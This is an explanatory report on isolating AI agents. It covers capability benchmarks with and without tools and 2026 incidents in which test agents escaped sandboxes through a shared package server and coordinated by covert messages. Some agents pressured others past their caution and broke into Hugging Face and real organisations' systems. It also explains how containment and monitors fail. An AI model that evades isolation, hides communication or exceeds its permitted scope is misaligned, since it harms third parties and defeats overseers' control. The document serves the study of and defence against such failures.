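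The safety lead's role conflicts with a strict reading of least privilege. An operator who lets each coder write only to its own part of a program limits the damage one agent can do, but also prevents it from repairing a dangerous fault elsewhere. In these experiments, every coder could already edit the shared files. Telling one of them to do so brought most of the benefit on the sepsis task, but helped little on the news task without the safety document. An operator with stricter permissions would have to give the lead wider access than the other coders, which would also make the lead the most valuable agent for an attacker to deceive.

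## What a cut-off system can still do and what it cannot

An agent that can write only to its own part of a program may have the ability to repair a fault elsewhere, but it lacks the opportunity. Ability here means what a model's weights enable it to do when it has everything a task needs, and opportunity means what the harness, sandbox and network allow in a particular setting.

### Ability and opportunity

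Isolation limits a model's opportunities to act without reducing its abilities. A model in a sealed sandbox has the same weights as a connected copy, so it can do everything the connected copy can as soon as someone restores the connection. Modest results from an isolated agent therefore don't show that the model would be harmless with more access.

A test score can reflect both a model's ability and the restrictions placed on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 engineering and science tasks that an agent does by typing commands, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Both ran in Claude Code at maximum effort, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference, though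 each score has a standard error of up to two points.

A harness can make a much larger difference. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% in a standard harness meant to treat all developers' models alike, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. Someone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

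Giving a system more access doesn't help it do tasks that are beyond its ability. OSWorld 2.0 gives an agent control of a whole virtual computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Fable 5.1 met every requirement of a task in only 41.7% of its attempts, although a few of the failures may be due to its safeguards, because Anthropic scored an attempt as zero whenever the safeguards intervened.

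The line between a system's abilities and its tools isn't perfectly sharp, since using a tool well is itself an ability. A model with a search engine still has to think of searching, choose the right words and recognise a bad result.

### Current knowledge

A model's weights contain nothing published after its training data ends, which for Fable 5.1 is June 2026. Without a connection, Fable 5.1 has no information about the successor Anthropic released on 9 November, or about any security fix since June to the library in the earlier coding example, unless someone puts that information in its context.

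An isolated model keeps everything it learned before it was cut off, but it can't look up a fact it is unsure of, so it must either decline to answer or risk a mistake. When Anthropic asked factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

Humanity's Last Exam tests models with and without tools on much harder questions. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects and are designed to be difficult for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. Anthropic ran it once with the model alone and once with web search, page fetching and code execution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows use figures that R&D World (2026), a research trade magazine, collected in June from the developers' own publications.

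| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Each row compares a model with itself on the same questions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also capped both runs at a million tokens per question. It blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers. Anthropic limited the fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, after finding that a less restricted tool could let a model run code outside its sandbox.

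The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of internet access, because the run with tools also added code execution, which works offline. A model with an offline sandbox would probably score between the two figures. Small differences between rows mean little, because R&D World's June figures for Mythos 5, 59.0% and 64.5%, are about a point higher than those Anthropic published in September.

The models that did better without tools gained less from them. Stronger models may have more of the needed facts in their weights, or the questions they still miss may be ones that searching can't answer. The exam understates how much the web helps with everyday questions, because its makers avoided questions that are easy to look up. A cut-off model can only guess, for example, which version of a library came out last week.

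A cut-off system loses very little of its ability in mathematics. The ArXivMath benchmark takes its problems from the summaries of recent research papers. Mythos 5.1 tried 49 of them four times each and scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of five answers out of 196. The papers date from June 2026, the last month of the model's training data, so the model may have seen some of the results.

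Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that software can check. The checking software and its libraries can run on a disconnected computer, so this kind of work doesn't inherently need internet access.

A cut-off system cannot do research on the web. DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research questions, scores reports partly on the quality of their citations. Anthropic gave its models web search for this test. Without search, a model could cite only sources it remembered and couldn't open them to check.

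### Action on outside systems

An agent without a network connection can't send an email, issue a refund or submit a change to a shared repository. It can still do nearly all the work leading up to these actions.

ProgramBench shows how much programming an agent can do without the internet. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It may not use the internet or tools that turn the program back into source code. The programs range from small utilities to the SQLite database. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on 166 tasks. Anthropic left out another 34 tasks because their tests were unreliable.

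A comparison with a run that had internet access would mean little, because the original programs are open source and the agent could look for their code online. Some of that code may also be in the model's training data, so the score may reflect memory as well as skill.

Tools that work on local files can matter more than a network connection. In three further tests, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 alone with the same model using a container and an image-cropping tool. The container held the file in question and standard software libraries.

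| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | read values from specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | answer professional questions from long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how closely two solid shapes overlap, with 1 for a perfect match. The container helps on BenchCAD because the model can run its code, look at the resulting shape and correct it. In Chartography, the model can enlarge part of a chart and measure it. The container added little in GDP.pdf because the documents were already in the model's context in the run without tools. The two older models in the same test, Fable 5 and Opus 5, gained 4.4 and 2.1 points.

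A sandbox with no network could offer both of these tools with little loss of speed, since they work on files already in the sandbox. An operator who disables code execution as well as the network may therefore lose far more capability than one who disables only the network.

Rules on individual actions also limit what a system can do, even when the connection stays open. CaMeL, for example, completed somewhat fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended system.

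The harder loss for a cut-off agent is feedback from real use. It cannot install a change on a live server, watch for errors and try again, as a connected agent can. It can test against a copy of the server, but the copy will lack some of the traffic, data and unusual settings that cause failures in practice. For example, the billing agent could test a refund on a simulated payment system and not learn that the real one rejects refunds on invoices older than 90 days.

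### Help from other instances

An instance that can't communicate with others has to do the whole task itself, within one context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes how a team can divide the work. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search the web at the same time. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its findings.

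On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

The single agent and the team had the same lead model and took the same test, but they processed different amounts of text. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. If the two averages come from similar tasks, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore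 come from doing more work, which a single agent could partly match by running longer. The team also included a second model, so the comparison doesn't show what communication alone contributes.

The team's lead is smaller in more recent figures. According to R&D World, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% in a team, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. Each pair compares a model with itself, but a team normally uses more tokens, so these figures don't isolate the value of communication either. Mythos 5 had little room to improve on its single-agent score, and the team's gain of 5.3 points, though small next to 90.2%, cut its failures by 44%.

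Anthropic tested two kinds of agent team on ProgramBench in September 2026. In one, five equal agents each had a separate copy of the project and exchanged messages and code. In the other, a lead agent decided how many subagents to create and gave them instructions.

The five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. The team made up of a lead agent and subagents had a smaller speedup but finished with the highest score. Both teams used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score.

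All three arrangements used the same tasks and the same model, except in under 1% of turns, when a safety filter intervened and another model took over. Anthropic calculated the times from fixed processing speeds, so busy servers couldn't distort them. But each agent in a team had its own limit of a million tokens, so the five agents together could use up to five times as many tokens as the single agent.

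On programming tasks like these, working alone mostly makes an instance slower. The disadvantage is greater when a task involves more material than fits in one context, as broad research often does. In 2025 Anthropic warned that most programming tasks were a poor fit for teams of agents, because the parts depend on one another and agents were bad at coordinating. The ProgramBench results suggest that this is now less of an obstacle.

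An operator can recover some of the speed of parallel work without letting instances communicate. Ordinary software can divide a task, give each part to a separate instance and join the finished results. This works for going through a list of companies, but it works badly for writing a program in which one instance's decision changes what another must write. In that case, the problem appears only after both have finished.

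### Memory across tasks

If the harness saves nothing, every instance starts with the same weights and instructions. It still has access to its whole current task if the task fits in its context. But it has no record of which repairs failed yesterday, how the user likes reports laid out, or where an earlier instance found the right file.

Anthropic had Fable 5 play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which a player builds up a deck over many rounds, and let it keep notes in files. The notes improved its performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, though this ratio doesn't show how large either gain was. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, stronger models gained less from tools. As models get better at using their own notes, a ban on memory may reduce their performance more.

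A ban on writing files can also interfere with a single long task. The lead agent in the 2025 research system saved its plan at the start because the harness would cut off anything in its context beyond 200,000 tokens. An operator who wants no memory between tasks can let the agent keep notes while it works, then delete them when the task ends. The agent can then keep track of its progress during the task, and a planted instruction in the notes can't reach the next instance.

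### Local substitutes

Stored documents can replace part of the web if someone knows what the agent will need. The OfficeQA benchmark consists of questions about a large collection of old US Treasury bulletins. To answer them, the agent has to find the right tables and calculate with their figures. Anthropic put the text of the bulletins in a sandbox with code execution, and Fable 5.1 answered 80.2% of the questions correctly and 69.0% on a harder set of 133 questions.

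How staff prepare the documents also matters. On the harder set, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% with the bulletins as extracted text. Databricks, the data company that made the test, got 57.9% from Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, when the agent had to read the pages as images. The two harnesses may have differed in other ways, but Anthropic notes that scores drop substantially for every model that works from the original files. An organisation that fills an isolated server with scanned pages may therefore lose much of the benefit.

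A document store is only as current as its last delivery. AI laboratories can give agents a wider choice of material with a cached web, a stored collection of pages they can search and browse, but these pages also become outdated.

A software mirror lets a cut-off system install packages and gives it some current knowledge. If the mirror has a library version from October, an agent whose training data ends in June can read the new code and any included changelog, then run the project's tests to see what broke. It won't find forum posts where other developers explain an odd error.

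When a network rule also blocks hosted models, the organisation needs a model it can run on its own machines, such as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It can run several instances, so the agents can still work as a team inside the boundary. The supplier also can't switch off a downloaded copy, whereas Anthropic once suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and apologised to customers for the disruption.

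Hardware limits the choice of model. The Qwen model in Cohere's test takes up about 350 gigabytes, which is too much for the memory of a typical laptop or a single graphics processor. Storing each number in half a byte instead of two bytes would reduce the model to about 88 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The model also needs memory for the context of each task.

The best closed models are generally ahead of those that anyone can download, and more local hardware can't close that gap. An organisation that isolates its system gives up whatever the better model would have added. General rankings are a poor guide to the size of that loss, which depends on the work. A hospital that needs summaries of its own records may lose little with a weaker model, while a team that needs difficult software written may lose a lot. Each can measure the loss by running both models on the same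 harmless sample of its work, with the same tools and documents.

### Advice that people carry out

A system with no connection can still affect the outside world if someone acts on what it writes. For example, if a cut-off agent writes a fix for a company's servers and an administrator installs it, the fix runs with the administrator's rights. The sandbox has worked as intended, but the agent's output has reached servers the agent itself had no permission to access.

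Drug research shows how large an effect an AI system can have indirectly, through people who use its output. According to Anthropic, its protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5. In one example, the model matched or beat skilled people at protein design, using design software but no human help. A design is only a sequence of letters until a laboratory makes the protein. Removing the model's network access would not affect that step, because people take the design to the laboratory.

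Human review limits the effect of a cut-off system's output only as far as the reviewer understands that output. FrontierCode, a programming test, fails an otherwise correct answer if it changes files outside the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, when set to think longer, more often made small changes nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file or a new automated job. A reviewer checking a repair in one file can easily overlook an addition in another, and an automated job may run without anyone starting it.

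Isolation can make the advice less reliable. A connected model can check a drug dose against current guidelines, while a cut-off model has to rely on its weights and the documents it has been given. If the guidelines changed after its training data ended, the model may recommend an outdated dose with no sign that anything is wrong. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the model a local copy of the current guidelines and requiring it to cite the passage it used, so that the doctor can check it.

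An operator can also restrict what the system may return. If a program accepts only "approve" or "refer to a person" for each insurance claim, the model cannot recommend anything else. It can still approve the wrong claims, and the company no longer gets an explanation that would have helped someone notice the mistakes.

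## Isolation during training and testing at AI laboratories

To teach or measure an ability, a laboratory has to let the model use it. For example, a model has to run code to learn to repair software, and testing how well it attacks computers requires giving it computers to attack. AI laboratories therefore build environments that resemble the outside world, with tools and sometimes a network connection, and rely on isolation to keep the model's actions inside them.

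### Tools and missing safeguards

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran such tasks in containers where the agent could type commands, run Python programs, use a browser and install packages. Some tasks had no network access, while others let the agent get packages from an internal server or web pages through a service that enforced OpenAI's rules.

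Tests of dangerous abilities also need tools. In ExploitGym, for example, a set of 898 tasks, an agent has to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI switches off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work for this test, because it needs to know the model's underlying ability before deciding which safeguards a released version should have.

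In July 2026, AISI, an outside tester, asked agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, AISI turned off the classifiers and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

Models may also be less safe at this stage because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, they may not have finished their safety training. A laboratory may therefore run an unfinished model, without the usual filters, and instruct it to attack something. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns each stage a main protection: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards that block harmful use after release. If the sandbox fails during research, there may be little else to stop the agent.

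### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

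OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, without access to the internet or to one another, although it lets agents delegate work to other agents in some tasks through an official tool. But the agents shared a login for an internal package server, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Agents left messages for one another in the server's storage, which their login allowed, and reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the server.

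The first attempts to get around isolation came during training tasks that isolation had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through the package server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes there and added their own, and by 26 May some had internet access.

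OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took down the package server. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, restricted the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem hadn't realised how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July, agents were online and exchanging messages again.

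Several agents then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their tasks. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 workers, the units that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

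Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI identified the cause after an alert on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### What the agents did together

Once the instances were no longer separated, agents on different tasks could continue one another's work and combine their computing power. Some looked for flaws, others looked for credentials, and others coordinated. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect whatever access might help the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective".

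ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In some of these tests, the reasoning limit was far higher than in OpenAI's products.

The messages could also override an agent's caution. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected. Keeping instances apart can therefore also prevent one agent's bad decision from spreading to agents that would otherwise have stopped.

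The break-in did little to raise the agents' scores. Most had already worked out the right flag from material online. They continued because the published version of ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further intrusion added nothing to their scores.

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. The model had sometimes been rewarded for probing its environment or finding answers in forbidden places, which makes such behaviour more common. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to cooperate through the official tool taught them to look for other channels when that tool was missing. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the research model.

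A failure of isolation is harder to undo in training than in a test. Rebuilding the package server deleted the messages but did not change the model's weights. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new message board on 8 July had been in training while the old one existed. OpenAI later locked away the weights of the whole model family, and stopped training and running the research model and models derived from it.

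### What the production safeguards would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). The technical report also gives a reduction of more than 99% with Codex's harness and system prompt, compared with the short, generic prompts OpenAI gives research models. It describes the experiments as preliminary.

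The change didn't depend on new weights, so a test with a minimal prompt may show what a model can do but greatly overstate how often a released product would do it. Even so, a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a laboratory that runs huge numbers of agents. If 10% of runs had led to an attack before, 100 in every 100,000 still would after the reduction.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour.

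Only some of these safeguards would have interfered with the test. A classifier that blocks attacks on software would make ExploitGym pointless, but a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person doesn't limit the agent's performance on the assigned task. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all RL training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

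### Anthropic's tests and its October review

Agents can also get internet access through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet.

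Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic reports that each case involved a single instance, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. Only the network boundary had failed. In some cases the model tried to stop the task.

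The false instructions explain part of this behaviour, since attacking a simulated company harms nobody. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm. A laboratory therefore can't count on a model to stop by itself when the model has evidence that the isolation has failed.

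AISI, by contrast, had deliberately turned on internet access for its tests. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Live internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time, but no longer is.

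At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

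On 9 October, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the cases it describes, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or bypassed the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

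*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a test from sending a form to a real agency, whatever the model does. But some of the cases in the review came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, where employees may need the live web for their work. A ban on web access only during evaluations does not cover that use, which has to rely on other safeguards.

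### OpenAI's move to a cached web

OpenAI had tightened its isolation before it gave up live access in training. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research environment, and it later removed the package server completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a new requirement that breaking into one sandbox or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

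The technical report explains how OpenAI planned to meet this requirement. High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in virtual machines, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls, so a mistake in one set should not open both. The code must not be able to change its own network limits. Any remaining shared service needs its own isolation, so that code can't use it to get around the other controls.

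One of OpenAI's models still reached the internet on 20 September because of a wrong setting. The company paused the training until the end of the month while it developed and tested new protections, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced ("frontier") models without internet access. It considered this the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security.

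The models now train on stored copies and simulated versions of the web. With stored pages, a model can still practise choosing search terms, following links, comparing sources and citing them. A simulated website can also respond to actions. For example, a model could fill in a form on a simulated government site, and the grader could check every field without any agency receiving the form. A model would find it harder to practise following breaking news or using an online service that nobody has copied.

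A stored copy of the web must also contain what the tasks require. The agents that left notes in May were missing particular files, and OpenAI found that models probed their environment most when the tools or internet access they expected didn't work. A laboratory that cuts off the internet without changing the tasks may make more of them impossible and prompt more attempts to get out. OpenAI is therefore also rewarding models during training when they report a broken task or stop safely.

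A web service described as "cached" can still connect to the internet, just as a software mirror does when it fetches missing packages on request. OpenAI's earlier web service, WebCache, could also pass requests to live sites, and in May agents used it to create new material on Hugging Face. Under the rules in the August report, some lower-risk research could still fetch live pages through a cached service if OpenAI approved the individual case.

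A lab can cut off a model without disconnecting the whole data centre. Researchers still have to start training runs and collect results, and monitors have to alert staff at any hour. These connections can run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't use them directly. OpenAI checks its approved network connections for intrusions, data leaks and unusual volumes of traffic. It also has its own models attack the boundaries to find weaknesses. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models found holes in the new environment.

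A more complete separation would disconnect AI data centres from the internet. Сизов quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told *Fortune* that this would require research teams to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they were located. Adler doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. A cached web avoids much of this burden because only the model loses internet access, not the researchers.

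### The costs, and how much realism a test needs

Even the less drastic measures have slowed OpenAI's research. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then had to decide whether each workload was safe to resume. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, separately from the September pause. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in late August.

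OpenAI describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training runs and tests of Astra, a more capable model then in development, had to wait until engineers could move them to stricter environments, with safety research given priority. Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed also requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it.

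The main scientific objection to isolation is that it can make tests unrealistic and their results wrong. Real attackers can download tools and look up recently published flaws, so a test that prevents this may underestimate the danger. A model may also notice that it is using a stored copy of the web, because no page is newer than the day the copy was made. If it recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would after release.

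Laboratories can solve much of the first problem by putting the necessary tools and documents inside the sandbox. They can test a model's skill at attacking a company's network on a copy of that network, if the copy is good enough. The second problem is harder because it concerns how a model behaves when it takes its surroundings to be real. A more convincing copy helps only until the model detects a flaw in it.

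Live access can also make a test less accurate. The agents that got online during ExploitGym found ways to obtain flags without doing the intended work, so those results no longer measured the ability OpenAI wanted to test. A closed environment is both safer and more accurate for testing whether one agent can find and exploit a flaw by itself.

A laboratory has a stronger case for a live connection when it is testing how a finished product uses that connection, for example whether it handles current news or a changed website correctly. The laboratory can run these tests after safety training, with the production harness and safeguards, since the purpose is to see how the product behaves. It has much less reason to give live access to an unfinished model with its safeguards off, because the model's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to take part.

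## How far isolation can be relied on

A laboratory can disconnect an agent from the internet, but it still has to take results out of the sandbox, and every result carries information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty for ordinary programs, where a customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without letting the program pass that data to anyone but the customer.

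Such a program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking information. Bad work produces wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence, so an operator who has never noticed one may have missed it.

Lampson sorts possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce, such as its bill. Covert channels are features nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

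The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson considers this impractical because almost every program needs the operating system's services, and even those can leak. A more workable rule lets the program call others if each is either trustworthy or also confined. OpenAI's setup did not meet this rule in 2026, because isolated agents could call a package server that had its own internet connection and flaws that made it untrustworthy.

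Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry as an easier alternative to closing it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

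Limiting capacity works for legitimate channels too. If an isolated model can answer only "approve" or "refer to a person" for each of 10,000 insurance claims, its answers contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A single free-text answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 bytes. A 32-byte encryption key would fit in either, so even the stricter limit can't protect a very small secret.

### The older argument about confining an advanced AI

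Philosophers took up the same problem for AI systems far more capable than people. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Isolation would prevent an oracle from taking over other computers or copying itself to them, and people could study each answer before acting on it. The paper also considers resetting the oracle between questions so that it can't pursue a plan across several answers. Lampson had likewise required a confined program to keep no memory between calls.

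An oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, can still influence the people who read its answers. A sufficiently capable one might persuade them to release it, or might give them advice with consequences they don't foresee. Vinge similarly argued in 1993 that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

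Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats isolation as a temporary supplement to giving the system safe aims. A failure of isolation may do little harm if the system's aims are safe, but otherwise isolation must never fail while the system exists. People will also want to use a very capable system for more than answering questions, and each new use requires another exception to its isolation.

Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only when all of them agree. Today's models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, which is some evidence against relying on such agreement.

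Moody (2026) reports that AI agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests created fake human identities and used them for social engineering, which means deceiving people to get past security. The agents weren't persuading anyone to let them out, because AISI had already given them internet access. The known escapes of 2026 exploited software and configuration errors, which the older argument treated as the easier part of the problem.

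The argument also assumes that developers can give a system safe aims before relying on those aims. They can't do this during training, so at that stage OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes to do what Bostrom wanted safe aims to do.

### Layers that fail together

No single wall is perfect, so engineers use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that an agent would have to defeat together. Suppose a laboratory has a sandbox, a network filter and a monitor that stops the run, and each fails once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

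0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million trials.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three layers once in 1,000 trials. The joint failure rate becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or just over one in 1,000. That is about a thousand times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Improving the layers hardly helps, as the table shows. It assumes that the common cause would defeat a fourth layer as well.

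| Arrangement | Joint failures per million trials, independent layers | Joint failures per million trials, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each failing once in 100 trials | 1 | 1,001 |
| Four such layers | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Three layers, each failing once in 1,000 trials | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Three original layers, common cause ten times rarer | 1 | 101 |

Testing each layer separately would probably not reveal the common cause, which raises a layer's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. Chance alone shifts the result of a 1,000-trial test by about 0.3 percentage points. To find a common cause, engineers have to look for passwords, services, software and people that several layers depend on.

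OpenAI's agents shared both a login and a package server. On 9 July, two agents in separate runs took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls then blocked a connection from one of them, as a second layer should, but the agent got around them through the package server. That server also carried messages between agents, so one weak service undermined separation both from the network and between instances. One of the lessons OpenAI lists is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

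Containers on one machine share a kernel, and several alarms may depend on the same person on call. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same things as the agent. Even Airlock, which puts the supervisor in a separate virtual machine, relies on the same firmware to protect both machines.

Agents can also make failures less independent. Once one agent finds a flaw and tells others about it, they can start their own attempts from a method that works.

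When an OpenAI model reached the internet from a training sandbox in September, two of the protections failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. One case can't show whether the two failures had a common cause, but it suggests that the shutdown would fail more than once in 100 uses, since a more reliable one would have been unlikely to fail here. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were then pushing for AI "kill switches". These can fail in the same way, so operators need to test them regularly.

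The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier. If, for example, failures become ten times rarer while the damage from each grows a hundredfold, the expected damage is ten times higher.

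### The dispute in 2026

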